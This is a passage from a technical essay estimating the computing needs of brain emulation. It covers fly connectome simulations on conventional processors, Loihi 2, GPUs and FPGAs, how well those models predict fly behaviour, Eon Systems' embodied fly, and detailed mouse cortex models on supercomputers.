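The voltage response to a single spike peaks after about 9 milliseconds at 0.16w. A spike through one contact therefore raises the voltage by at most 0.04 millivolts, and a single spike can make its target fire only if the connection has at least about 160 contacts. Spikes that arrive in quick succession add up, so a neuron firing steadily at 100 spikes per second can bring its target to threshold with about 50 contacts.

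The usual time step is 0.1 milliseconds. In each step, v moves 0.5% of the way towards g, and g shrinks by 2%. Neurons in the model fire only when something drives them, so most of the estimated 6 billion operations per simulated second go into updating cells that stay at rest.

Shiu and colleagues ran the model in Brian 2, a widely used simulator for spiking networks. One simulated second took about five minutes on one processor thread, 300 times slower than real time. They ran each experiment 30 times because the stimulus spikes arrive at random times. To find out which neurons the feeding response depends on, they silenced 200 neurons one at a time, at eight levels of sugar stimulation. If they ran every combination 30 times, the search took 48,000 runs, or 4,000 hours on one thread. The runs are independent, so a laboratory can spread them over as many ordinary processors as it has.

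### Fifty million synapses or fifteen million

Descriptions of the fly model give it either 50 million or 15 million synapses, and both figures are right, depending on what is counted. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, which presented the FlyWire map, counts each link between a sending site and a receiving site as one synapse, for a total of about 50 million. A single sending site in a fly often faces several receiving cells, so it adds several synapses to that total. Merging all the contacts from one neuron to another leaves about 15 million connections, with an average of just over three contacts each.

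Merging the contacts between each pair of neurons into one connection reduces the amount of data and loses nothing in a point-neuron model like this one. At eight bytes per item, 15 million connections take 120 megabytes and 50 million contacts take 400. So a wiring file of a few hundred megabytes is about the right size, depending on its format and what else it records. A total of 5 million synapses would match neither count unless it left out the weaker connections.

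### What the Sandia team measured

In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025), Wang, Theilman and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories moved the model onto Intel's neuromorphic chip Loihi 2. They compared it with two programs on conventional processors, Brian 2 and STACS. STACS is a simulator that divides a network among several processes. The team used eight, which exchanged spikes every millisecond, less than the 1.8-millisecond delay.

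In their main test, taken from the feeding experiments, they drove about 20 sugar-sensing neurons at 150 spikes per second, and about 0.3% of the brain's neurons responded. Activity across the whole brain averaged only about 0.1 spikes per neuron per second. They then ran load tests in which every neuron fired at random at a set rate. For these tests they made the weights so small that arriving spikes had almost no effect, which kept activity from growing out of control while still requiring the computer to deliver every spike. The table gives the computing time in seconds for one simulated second.

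| | Sugar test | 0.5 spikes/s | 2 spikes/s | 5 spikes/s | 10 spikes/s | 40 spikes/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brian 2, 0.1 ms step | 4.4 | 10.1 | 10.2 | 10.7 | 11.5 | 14.0 |
| STACS, 0.1 ms step | 2.7 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 8.4 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 12 Loihi 2 chips, 0.1 ms step | 0.054 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.95 | 1.7 | 5.8 |
| 12 Loihi 2 chips, 1 ms step | 0.012 | 0.096 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 1.4 | 4.8 |

In the sugar test with a 0.1-millisecond time step, Loihi 2 was 82 times faster than Brian 2 and about 19 times faster than real time. At this rate, the search that would take 4,000 hours on one thread at the 2024 speed would take about 43 minutes, not counting the time for loading and reading results.

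Shiu and colleagues report five minutes, almost 70 times as long as Brian 2's 4.4 seconds. A newer processor is unlikely to account for all of that difference. The five minutes cover a whole trial, so they may include reading the wiring from disk and assembling the network, whereas Wang and colleagues give the time per second of simulated activity. By either figure, the model runs on a conventional computer, but slower than real time.

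As firing rises from 0.5 to 40 spikes per neuron per second, Brian 2 slows by 38%, while Loihi 2 slows about thirtyfold. Brian 2 slows less because it updates all 140,000 neurons at every step, whether or not they fire. These 1.4 billion updates per simulated second set a minimum run time of several seconds. The minimum is higher in the load tests than in the sugar test, probably because the program also has to draw a random number for every neuron at every step. Delivering spikes adds comparatively little time. With 15 million connections, 40 spikes per neuron per second produce 600 million deliveries per simulated second, and the extra deliveries lengthen the run by less than four seconds.

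Loihi 2 divides the same neuron updates among 1,440 small cores, each handling about 100 neurons, so the fixed time these updates take almost disappears. The remaining time goes to delivering spikes and grows in proportion to activity. Going from 0.5 to 40 spikes per second adds 5.6 seconds to the Loihi 2 run, more than it adds to the Brian 2 run. The twelve neuromorphic chips were therefore no better than a conventional simulator at delivering additional spikes, and their advantage came from updating the neurons in parallel. The runs with a longer time step fit this explanation. A 1-millisecond step cuts the neuron updates tenfold and makes the sugar test more than four times faster, but it saves only 17% of the run time at 40 spikes per second, where deliveries take most of the time.

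Loihi 2's large advantage in the sugar test thus depends partly on the assumption that a fly's neurons are silent until stimulated. If a better model needed background activity of 10 spikes per second throughout the brain, the chips would run slower than real time and less than seven times faster than Brian 2. At the three spikes per second assumed in the estimates above, they would still run faster than real time.

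Wang and colleagues also timed the network with spike recording switched off, because Loihi 2 has to pass recorded spikes to an ordinary processor on each chip, which slows the network considerably. An experimenter who wants to know the activity of every neuron would have to wait longer than these timings.

### Fitting the wiring onto Loihi 2

A computer with one large memory can store the fly's connections in any order, but each Loihi 2 core has only 128 kilobytes for its own neurons' connections. Most fly neurons have a modest number of inputs, but one receives connections from 10,356 others. A core that held only that neuron would have about 12 bytes for each input. The same memory also has to hold instructions for sending spikes and a buffer for incoming ones. Wang and colleagues found that some of the most heavily connected neurons would not fit on any core.

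The team first sent one message per spike to each core that contained any of the sender's targets. The receiving core then looked up the targets in its own list. This kept the number of messages down, but every connection still needed its own entry. The team had to cap the inputs of the largest neurons at 4,096, sampling some connections and rescaling their weights to make up for the rest. Even then, the network filled 20 chips.

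The second solution relied on many weights being equal. If 300 neurons each make one excitatory contact with the same target, their spikes all have the same effect, so the core can store one entry for all 300. Weights on the chip took nine bits, which allows 512 values, so no neuron could need more than 512 entries. The most any neuron needed was 165. The connectome now fitted on 12 chips with no connections removed, and memory was 56% full on average. The remaining limit was the size of the instructions for sending spikes.

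The drawback is that a neuron that fires must send a separate message for each of its targets, up to 9,783 in all. This explains much of the slowdown in busy networks, but the second method still ran faster than the first in early tests.

The method also depends on weights that never change. If the 300 connections could learn, any connection that grew stronger than the others would need its own entry, and after enough learning most would. The neuron with 10,356 inputs would again be too large for a core. The 12-chip result therefore applies to a fly brain that cannot form memories. A version that could learn would need more memory per core or a different way of dividing large neurons.

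The chip's nine-bit weights caused a smaller problem. They could represent only values from −256 to 255, but the strongest connections in the map have about 2,000 contacts. Wang and colleagues capped 1,091 weights, 0.007% of the total, and some neurons then fired noticeably faster than in Brian 2. The same differences appeared when they made the same approximations in STACS, so they attributed the differences to the approximations rather than to a fault in the hardware version.

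### Graphics cards

A graphics card has many times the memory the fly model needs, and timings for a different network suggest that it is also fast enough. *Performance benchmarking*, from the microcircuit-pd14-model project, collects results for the Potjans-Diesmann cortical circuit, the 77,000-neuron test case described earlier. Simulating each second of the circuit's activity took a single card 1.8 seconds in 2018. In 2021, it took one card about 1.06 seconds and another 0.7 seconds.

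That circuit has about half as many neurons as the fly brain but 20 times as many connections, and at its normal firing rate it makes close to a billion deliveries per simulated second. The fly model makes only 600 million even at 40 spikes per neuron per second. A card that runs the cortical circuit in real time should therefore run the fly brain at least as fast, unless the fly's uneven wiring slows the simulation. It might somewhat, because graphics cards work best when thousands of identical calculations run together, and a neuron with 10,000 targets takes much longer to process than one with 50. *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?* (2026) ran its simulations of fly circuits on a single consumer card, an Nvidia RTX 5090.

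### Connectomes that include the nerve cord

The FlyWire map covers only the brain. Most of the neurons that move a fly's legs and wings lie in the ventral nerve cord, the counterpart of our spinal cord, so a model of walking needs both. Two recent connectomes each cover the brain and cord of a single fly, one male and one female.

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) turned the female map into a network with the same equations and constants as the 2024 model. Their network has 172,433 cells, including 6,404 labeled non-neuronal in the map, and 35.7 million contacts merged into 11.75 million connections. In *FPGAFly*, Ye (2026) simulated a male network with 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections.

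Adding the nerve cord therefore means about 20% more neuron updates than the brain alone. The number of deliveries is harder to predict, because the male network has about 70% more connections than the FlyWire brain, while the female network has about 20% fewer despite covering more of the animal. Two flies of the same species are unlikely to differ by a factor of two, so the gap more likely reflects how completely the researchers traced the cells and how strictly they filtered the detected synapses. A connection count from one map is therefore only a rough guide to the load from another. This uncertainty matters little for a quiet network on a conventional processor, because neuron updates take most of the time.

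Minnick and colleagues ran their network in Brian 2 at the usual 0.1-millisecond step. Each run had two processor cores and 12 gigabytes of memory, no more than a good laptop has. The connections need only about 94 megabytes at eight bytes each. The remaining memory was available for the simulator and a virtual fly body, which exchanged signals with the network every 50 milliseconds of simulated time.

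The number of runs again added more to the total computation than the size of the brain did. One navigation experiment put 20 simulated flies through nine arenas with three versions of the wiring, making 540 runs of up to 20 seconds each, or up to three hours of simulated time. At the speeds Wang and colleagues measured for Brian 2 on the smaller FlyWire network, this would take 13 to 42 hours of computing, not counting the body. A small cluster can finish it in an afternoon. The slowdown didn't affect the experiment, because the computer can pause the virtual body while it calculates the brain's next step.

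A brain emulation that controls a physical robot must run in real time, and Ye set out to achieve this on cheap hardware. The male network ran on a single FPGA, a chip whose circuits an engineer can rearrange after manufacture. The voltages and inputs of its 166,700 neurons would take 6.83 million bits in their original format, but the chip had only 6.27 million bits of internal memory available for them. They could not go in the external memory either, because reading and writing every neuron's state at every step would need 17 gigabytes per second, and the external memory can supply only 2.56. The connections could go there, because the chip needs a neuron's connections only when that neuron fires.

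Ye made the neuron states fit by compressing each one from 41 bits to 24. Part of the saving came from the 2.2 milliseconds after a spike, when a neuron's voltage and input are both zero and the chip needs to store only how much of the pause remains. Values outside the normal range were rounded more coarsely. Over 20 simulated seconds, only 42% of spikes exactly matched the uncompressed version, because small rounding differences grow in a network like this. The population's overall firing stayed almost the same, with correlations above 0.99 between the two versions.

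The other difficulty was the size of the queue of spikes in transit. If the chip stored a separate entry for each target when a neuron fired, the queue could reach 195 megabytes. Ye's design records only which neuron fired and looks up its targets 1.8 milliseconds later, when the spike is due. A neuron cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds, so it never has two spikes in transit, and the queue cannot exceed 1.3 megabytes. This design cut traffic to the external memory by more than half without changing the results.

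Ye tested the system by feeding small images of handwritten digits into the model's visual neurons. In 2,000 tests, simulating 100 milliseconds of activity took 87 milliseconds on average and 93 at worst, slightly faster than real time. Continuous all-white images caused more activity, which raised the time to 108 milliseconds. Even with an ordinary digit, about 8% of the individual 0.1-millisecond steps ran slower than real time. A robot that needed a response at every step would require a faster chip or a design that copes better with bursts of spikes.

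## What the fly model gets right, and what that says about the detail required

A fly model runs on a laptop, so its wrong predictions must come from the equations, the constants or the wiring map, not from a shortage of computing power. Shiu and colleagues built the integrate-and-fire model of the whole fly brain and checked it against living flies for feeding and grooming.

### Testing the model on feeding and grooming

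A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis. The motor neuron MN9 lifts the rostrum, the largest segment of the proboscis, so the team could compare MN9's firing in the model with a visible movement. To activate a neuron in the model, they made it fire at random at a set rate, and to silence it, they deleted its outputs. In live flies, they controlled neurons with optogenetics, breeding flies whose chosen neurons carry a light-sensitive channel and then shining a light on them. They recorded neurons' activity with calcium imaging, in which a fluorescent protein brightens when a neuron is active.

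Shiu and colleagues started with ten cell types whose role in feeding they knew from earlier experiments. They then screened 106 cell types from the fly's feeding region, activating each in both the model and flies. Later they silenced 11 cell types in thirsty flies and offered the flies water.

| What the model had to predict | Correct |
|---|---|
| Which of the ten known cell types respond to sugar | 10 of 10 |
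| Which of the ten extend the proboscis when activated | 8 of 10 |
| Which cell types sugar feeding requires | 3 of the 5 known |
| Screen: whether activating a cell type lifts the rostrum | 101 of 106 |
| Whether silencing a cell type weakens the response to water | 9 of 11 |

Of the 164 predictions that the team could test, 91% agreed with the experiments. These predictions were answers to questions like those in the table, and they barely test how fast neurons fire. Shiu and colleagues think the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. Many of the answers were also easy to get right, because 92 of the 106 cell types in the screen do nothing to the rostrum. A model that always predicted no effect would have scored 87% on the screen. The fly model scored 95%, finding 10 of the 14 cell types that lift the rostrum and wrongly including one that doesn't. Excluding the screen,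 its accuracy is 84%, which is probably the fairer figure.

A few of the predictions are more impressive than the total because the answer wasn't obvious beforehand. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, but that even strong Ir94e activity would not stop a fly from responding to strong sugar, whereas bitter-sensing neurons can. Both predictions held up in live flies. In the grooming circuit, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae, JO-CE and JO-F, connect to the same grooming neuron through 103 and 78 contacts, respectively. Those counts suggest that both groups should drive it, but in the model only JO-CE did so strongly, and calcium imaging showed the same in flies. In the model, JO-F also excites three inhibitory neurons that cancel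 its own effect, which may explain the difference, though the team had not yet tested this.

To check that these results depended on the wiring, the team randomly shuffled the connection weights while keeping their overall distribution. Sugar neurons firing 100 times a second activated MN9 in every run with the true weights, but in only 1 run out of 100 with shuffled weights. So not every network with similar statistics would produce the same results. However, this is not a demanding test of the equations, because a random network is unlikely to link a few sugar neurons to one particular motor neuron.

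The predictions barely depend on the exact constants. Shiu and colleagues raised and lowered the effect of a single contact, the one constant they had adjusted themselves, by 30% and changed the sensory input to compensate. Accuracy stayed between 85% and 88%. When they made inhibition 50% stronger or weaker, accuracy was 88% to 89%. This helps anyone who has to guess the constants, but it also means that tests of this kind can't be used to determine them.

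Whether a connection excites or inhibits matters much more. Glutamate, which the model treats as inhibitory, can also excite neurons in flies. When the team assumed that it always excites, bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding, and the rate of false alarms in the screen rose from 1% to 16%.

### What the model leaves out

The model has no background activity, so inhibiting a neuron has no effect unless something else is driving it. The model therefore can't reproduce a circuit in which inhibiting one spontaneously active neuron frees another to fire. This may be why it failed to predict that activating a cell type called Phantom makes live flies extend the proboscis. Phantom inhibits a neuron called Scapula, and Scapula inhibits Roundup, which drives MN9. If Scapula is normally active in live flies, activating Phantom frees Roundup to fire. In the model, Scapula is already silent, so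 activating Phantom has no effect.

The model also predicted that the cell type Usnea would have no effect on feeding, but it has a strong effect in live flies. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can act on cells beyond the synapse. They reduced the activity of a gene that neurons need to make neuropeptides, in Usnea alone, and this impaired feeding, as silencing Usnea does. A single weight for each connection can't represent this kind of signal.

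The model has other gaps whose effects are harder to trace to a particular error:

- It has no electrical synapses, which pass current directly from cell to cell, because the images behind the map do not show them.
- It has no hunger, thirst or arousal, so it treats a fed fly and a starving one alike.
- Its weights never change, so it cannot learn.
- Its cells are all identical, and all of them spike, although some fly neurons never do.

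The review *Connectomes* argues that point-neuron models can predict the activity of populations but not of single cells. This seems too strict for the feeding circuit, where the model identified individual cell types that flies turned out to need, but it is consistent with the model's poor predictions of firing rates. The model also assumes that synaptic strength rises in proportion to the number of contacts, which the review says is probably wrong.

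### Fitting the constants of the visual system

If the constants differ from cell to cell and nobody has measured them, a modeller can try to infer them from what the circuit is for. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, did this for the pathways that detect motion. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and 1.5 million connections. Many cells in this part of the fly do not spike, so each model neuron has a voltage V that changes smoothly:

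τ · dV/dt = −V + E + (sum over inputs of a · N · f(V′)) + light

Here V′ is the voltage of a sending neuron, N is its number of contacts, and a is the strength and sign of one contact. The function f is zero for negative voltages and rises in proportion to positive ones. Only the photoreceptors receive the light term. All cells of a type have the same time constant τ and resting voltage E, and all connections from one type to another have the same a.

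The contact counts came from the connectome, and the signs mostly from data on which transmitters and receptors each cell type makes. That left 734 unknown numbers: 65 time constants, 65 resting voltages and 604 strengths. One very large cell type counts twice because the model treats its two parts separately. Without the connectome, a network with the same repeating layout would have had about 3 million unknowns.

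Lappalainen and colleagues trained the model to estimate the direction and speed of motion in clips from *Sintel*, an animated film for which the true motion at every point is known. A second, smaller network translated the neurons' voltages into a motion estimate. It received only the voltages at the current moment, so any comparison of past and present had to happen in the fly network. The training adjusted the 734 numbers to reduce the error, and used no recordings from real neurons. The team repeated the training to obtain 50 models.

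The researchers then compared the models with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Experiments had already shown whether brightening or dimming excites each of 32 cell types. The median of the 50 models was right for all 32, and the model that did best on the motion task was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 cells detect the motion of bright edges and T5 cells the motion of dark ones.

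Both the wiring and the training were necessary. With the measured wiring and random constants, the models still predicted responses to brightening and dimming well but predicted the direction of motion badly. When all excitatory cell types shared one set of constants, all inhibitory types another, and the few mixed types a third, the predictions were about as poor as with random constants.

In the whole-brain model, every cell is identical. That was good enough to predict which neurons start a feeding response, but detecting motion depends on timing, and for that the differences between cell types matter. Including those differences takes almost no extra computing, because the program stores a few more numbers per cell type and performs the same operations at each step.

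Fitting the models takes more computing than running them, but still not much. The models reached good performance after about 250,000 training steps, each using four clips of 0.8 seconds. That is nine days of simulated vision for one model and well over a year for all 50. If we count two operations per connection at each 20-millisecond time step, and triple the total to include the backward pass that works out the adjustments, fitting all 50 models takes roughly 2 × 10^16 operations. One H100 could do this in about five minutes at its rated speed, or in about three days at a thousandth of that speed. Hardware was therefore no obstacle to fitting this circuit, which has a third as many neurons as the whole fly brain.

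More detail did not always help. The supplement to *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* describes earlier attempts to model the very large cell CT1 as several compartments joined by electrical synapses. These models often oscillated, so the team went back to treating CT1's parts as separate cells, which experiments also supported. Each added mechanism has its own constants, and if these are wrong, the more detailed model can behave worse than the simple one.

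### How much the wiring leaves open

The 50 visual models had the same wiring and learned the same task, but they did not all work the same way. In a real fly, the T4 subtype T4c responds to upward motion. The models fell into three groups, in which T4c preferred upward motion, downward motion or neither. Their average errors on the motion task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. The upward group, which matches the real fly, had the lowest error, but by less than 0.4%. In the downward group, two of the cell types that feed into T4 had swapped roles, so the one that should respond to brightening responded to dimming and vice versa.

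Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied the problem in general. They used an artificial "teacher" network to stand for the brain and trained a "student" network to reproduce its activity. The student had the same connections as the teacher but was not given the properties of the teacher's neurons and synapses. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that a connectome is often not enough to determine a network's activity, even when the network has to perform a specific task.

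A very small circuit shows how this can happen. Suppose a neuron excites itself through N contacts, each of strength a, and receives a steady input I. By the equation above, with E set to zero, its voltage settles at

V = I / (1 − aN), with an effective time constant of τ / (1 − aN)

A connectome might give N = 10. If a is 0.05, the neuron doubles its input, and its activity takes twice as long to decay as an unconnected cell's. If a is 0.09, both factors are ten. If a is 0.11, aN is greater than 1 and the activity grows without limit. The same wiring diagram could therefore produce a simple relay, a short-term memory or a seizure. Recording the neuron's response to one known input would distinguish between them.

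Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that the same remedy works in large networks. Recordings from a small subset of neurons can be enough to make the student's activity match the teacher's, and their theory indicates which neurons are most worth recording. In the visual models, a recording from T4c alone would rule out the wrong groups and settle the roles of the two swapped cell types. *Graph Neural Networks Recover Interpretable Circuit Models from Neural Activity* recovered the wiring and dynamics of a network of 13,741 neurons from its activity. That activity was simulated by the fitted visual model, not recorded from a living fly.

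That is a serious limitation of both results. Teacher and student differ only in their constants, but a fly brain contains neuropeptides and electrical synapses, for which the student may have no equations. In recordings, two neurons can also appear to influence each other when an unrecorded neuron drives both. For this reason, *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes stimulating neurons and measuring the effects, using the connectome to choose where to look. Its analysis of a simplified fly model suggests that the brain's activity breaks down into many small, nearly independent circuits. If so, experimenters could test the brain one circuit at a time.

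### Eon's embodied fly

Eon Systems' March 2026 announcement went well beyond feeding circuits. A version published by Human Progress credited the simulated fly's behaviour to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics" and gave the brain model's accuracy as 95%. That figure matches the result of the screen, 101 out of 106, but accuracy across all predictions was 91%. Philip Shiu, the 2024 model's first author, is Eon's head of engineering and holds equity in the company.

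A few days later, Eon Systems published a more careful account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The brain is the 2024 integrate-and-fire model, which receives input from the visual model of Lappalainen and colleagues. The body is NeuroMechFly, an existing physics simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. Brain and body take turns, each running for 15 milliseconds. Contact with virtual sugar or dust makes the matching sensory neurons fire, and the activity spreads through the connectome. The program then reads a handful of output neurons: two for steering, one for forward speed, one type for grooming, and MN9 for feeding. A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, the cells that carry commands from the brain to the body.

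Controllers separate from the connectome move the legs, and they were trained to imitate the movements of real flies. Eon's engineers also chose by hand how strongly a touch should drive a sensory neuron and how sharply the body should turn when a steering neuron fires. They describe the visual input as somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does. Escape from approaching objects works in the brain model alone but is not yet connected to the body.

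Eon compares this arrangement to driving a car, where the positions of the steering wheel and pedals tell you most of what the car will do. The comparison is fair, but it means the brain model only operates the controls. The fly's walk is the most lifelike thing in the video, but it is not evidence about the brain model. The feeding and grooming responses come from the connectome, but the 2024 model had already produced them without a body.

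Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a model of the worm *C. elegans*'s nervous system to a virtual fly body, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. The team used reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs, and the fly walked. Srinivas Turaga, one of the scientists behind the visual model that Eon used, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body in Eon's way might produce a walking fly, and that without the details of how Eon built its fly, nobody could tell whether it was more accurate than a random network.

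The parallel is not exact. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning, but Eon describes controllers trained by imitation and connections set by hand. A learned translation between brain and body can compensate for errors in the brain more than a fixed one can. Judging by the 2024 shuffling experiment, a fly with scrambled weights would probably fail to eat when it reached the sugar, but it would still walk convincingly whenever its forward-speed neuron fired. Eon could settle the question by running the same body and hand-set connections with a shuffled connectome, which is close to the control that Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggested to The Transmitter.

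Eon concedes most of this, and warns in its post against treating the result as proof that wiring alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour. Shiu told The Transmitter that the fly is "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. He has a financial interest in the stronger claim, which makes his concession more credible. But Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, had seemingly confirmed on X that the company had uploaded a fly, according to Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation research. Carboncopies wants researchers to agree on definitions and criteria for success. Eon says it is drafting its own framework for measuring how faithful an emulation is.

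Replacing the fly's lower motor system with controllers may be a larger omission than it looks. A map of the fly's entire nervous system, published in *Nature* in June 2026, traces how the brain and nerve cord interact with the rest of the body. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, local circuits handle much of the control of behaviour and then coordinate with one another, which challenges the idea that the brain controls behaviour centrally. If that is right, a simulated brain that sends a few commands to ready-made controllers produces behaviour differently from a fly, however good the brain model becomes.

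### The worm as a harder test

The Decoder contrasted Eon's fly with OpenWorm, a project to simulate *C. elegans*, partly because the worm's nervous system is so much smaller. Simulating the worm's 302 neurons as simple point cells takes about 12 million operations per simulated second, which desktop computers could manage in the 1990s. Simulating them as five-compartment cells with full ion currents takes about a billion. The 1986 map of the worm's wiring includes the electrical synapses that the fly maps lack. Nobody has yet emulated the worm, which suggests that wiring and computing power are not enough.

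Shiu and colleagues cite recent work that used calcium imaging to follow how activity spreads through the worm's nervous system. The anatomical connections alone predicted this spread poorly, partly because they leave out signals that travel outside the synapses. This is the same problem as with Usnea, but across a whole nervous system.

A simple wiring model does well in a fly and badly in a worm, but the tests were different. In the fly, the team followed strong pathways from known sensory neurons to a known motor neuron, in circuits picked partly because biologists already understood them. The worm experiments measured how activity spreads through the nervous system in general. The fly model might do much worse on a test like that. Until somebody stimulates neurons throughout the fly brain and measures the response, the 91% figure applies only to circuits like the ones for feeding and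 grooming.

### What the fly can settle

The fly's advantage is that its brain is small enough for researchers to try every level of detail. Most modellers would consider 300 compartments with Hodgkin-Huxley currents per neuron far more than necessary. Simulating all 140,000 neurons at that level of detail in real time would still take only about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, less than half the rated 32-bit speed of a single H100. A laboratory could start from the simple model and add one feature at a time (background activity, different constants for each cell type, electrical synapses, neuropeptides, dendrites), fit each version to the same recordings, and test it on experiments not used in the fitting. Any feature that doesn't improve the predictions can be left out.

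The answer matters for larger brains because some features require much more computation than others. Separate constants for each cell type add almost no computation. Electrical synapses and neurons that signal without spikes add much more, because current or transmitter flows through them all the time, so a program has to update those connections at every step instead of only when a neuron spikes. This matters little in a fly, but the extra work grows with the number of such connections in a larger brain.

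A good result in the fly would not necessarily carry over to the mouse. Lappalainen and colleagues could treat most of their cells as points partly because many neurons in the fly's visual system are so small that the voltage is nearly the same throughout each cell. The main cells of the mammalian cortex are much larger, and their branches can respond separately to their own inputs. If well-fitted point neurons fail in the fly, they will probably fail in the mouse too, but success in the fly would not show how much detail a mouse neuron needs. Similarly, a learning rule that explains how a fly remembers an odour may not describe synapses in the cortex.

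In one version of their model of the fly visual system, Lappalainen and colleagues kept only the information about which cell types connect to which, and let training choose the connections between individual cells. That version still learned the motion task, but it predicted the activity of real neurons poorly. This is worrying for anyone modelling a mammal, because modellers of the mouse cortex have to work with roughly the same knowledge, at the level of cell types.

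## The mouse: from simplified cells to a detailed cortex on a supercomputer

A mouse brain has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly brain. The simple fly model needs less than half a gigabyte of memory, but a mouse model of the same kind needs about 1.8 terabytes, far more than a single processor can hold. Modellers therefore have to divide the network among many processors. They also have to generate most of its connections from statistics, because nobody has a connectome of a whole mouse brain.

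### Dividing the network and drawing its connections

Simulators commonly divide a network among processors by receiving neuron. Each processor takes a share of the neurons and stores every connection that ends on them, so two processors never update the same neuron at once. Lyu, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *CORTEX*, describe a simulator of this kind for Fugaku, Japan's flagship supercomputer.

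The drawback is that each neuron's targets are scattered across the machine. If a mouse neuron has 3,100 targets placed at random on 1,000 processors, the chance that a given processor holds none of them is about e^(−3.1), or 4.5%, so each spike has to reach about 955 processors. On 100,000 processors, each spike has to reach about 3,050, and nearly every message serves a single connection. Keeping neighbouring neurons on the same processor reduces the number of messages, because many connections in a brain are short.

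Drawing connections at random is easy to program. The modeller usually sets a separate probability for each pair of cell types, often one that falls with distance. The network then has the right number of connections on average, but those connections may be spread much too evenly across neurons. In the fly brain, 15 million connections give each neuron about 107 inputs on average. If a program drew the same number of connections with equal probability for every pair of neurons, nearly all neurons would have between 75 and 140 inputs. The best-connected one would have about 155, whereas one neuron in the real fly has 10,356. Separate probabilities for each cell type would reproduce some of this variation, but not the differences between cells of the same type.

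### Mouse-sized networks of simple cells

*Towards real-time, mouse-scale cortical simulations* (Modha, 2007) describes a network of 8 million point neurons that Modha's team at IBM ran on 4,096 processors of a BlueGene/L supercomputer. Each neuron had 6,300 synapses, for a total of about 50 billion, and the connections followed a synthetic pattern. The program advanced in one-millisecond steps. With neurons firing once per second on average, simulating one second took 10 seconds.

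The machine had a terabyte of memory, or about 20 bytes per synapse. That fits the estimates above, which allow 8 bytes for a synapse of fixed strength and another 8 for spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a rule that IBM's network included. Modha gives the true number of synapses as 8,000 per neuron, so the team probably stopped at 6,300 because the memory was full.

The label "mouse-scale" depends on whose cell count we use. Modha took the IBM network's 8 million neurons to be one hemisphere of a mouse's cortex. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who worked on the Fugaku model described below, puts the whole cortex at about 10 million neurons, which would make the IBM network about 80% of a cortex.

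Networks as large as a whole mouse brain followed within a few years. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists a later run with IBM's simulator, on the scale of a rat brain, with 58 million neurons and 8,000 synapses each. The total, about 460 billion synapses, is twice the estimate for a mouse's entire brain. At 7.2 spikes per neuron per second, each simulated second took 65 seconds. By 2012, the NEST simulator could run 64 million neurons on the K computer, Fugaku's predecessor, in under 600 seconds per simulated second. That network was a test of the software and resembled a mouse brain only in size. These runs show that hardware has been able to run a mouse-sized network of point neurons, slower than real time, for well over a decade.

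The same job now takes much less equipment. In 2021, a single graphics card could already run the Potjans-Diesmann cortical circuit, which has 77,000 neurons, slightly faster than real time. A whole mouse cortex of 10 million neurons is about 130 times as large, so about 130 such cards could run it with point neurons at a similar speed if exchanging spikes between cards took no time. The real speed would be lower because the exchange does take time, as Schöfmann and colleagues found when they went from four chips to eight. But 130 cards make a small cluster by current standards, and the model would still be practical for many experiments even if it ran ten times slower.

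Some recent point-neuron models of the mouse cortex also have better wiring than IBM's. They take the strength of connections between regions from tracing experiments, and use gene-expression data to set which cells excite their targets and which inhibit them. These data describe groups of cells, so the program still chooses individual connections at random.

### The detailed model on Fugaku

In November 2025, Kuriyama, Akira and colleagues presented a far more detailed model at SC25, a leading supercomputing conference. Their paper, *Microscopic-Level Mouse Whole Cortex Simulation*, describes a model of 86 cortical regions with 9 million multi-compartment neurons and 26 billion synapses, or about 2,900 synapses per neuron. Arkhipov told GeekWire that each neuron is a tree of "hundreds of compartments".

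A compartment's voltage V follows an equation of this kind:

C · dV/dt = −I(ion) − g(t) · (V − E) + sum over neighbours of (V′ − V)/R

Here C is the compartment's capacitance, I(ion) is the current through its ion channels, and g(t) is the conductance that active synapses open in the membrane. E is the voltage towards which those synapses pull the compartment, V′ is the voltage of a neighbouring compartment, and R is the resistance between the two compartments. After each spike, g rises and falls as the difference of two exponentials. The model also has 15 types of ion channel and changing calcium levels inside its cells, according to the University of Electro-Communications' Japanese announcement, *世界で最も精緻な仮想脳シミュレーションの一つが脳研究のあり方を変えようとする* (2025).

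The cells are less detailed than the number of compartments suggests. The simulator, Neulite, uses what the Allen Institute calls perisomatic models. Neulite's *Specifications and Limitations* explains that these copy the shape of a real neuron's branches but place the main ion channels around the soma, or cell body, and replace the axon with a simplified one. The input branches therefore behave much like passive cables. They delay and weaken incoming signals but can't produce local spikes, which are one of the main reasons for giving a model neuron branches.

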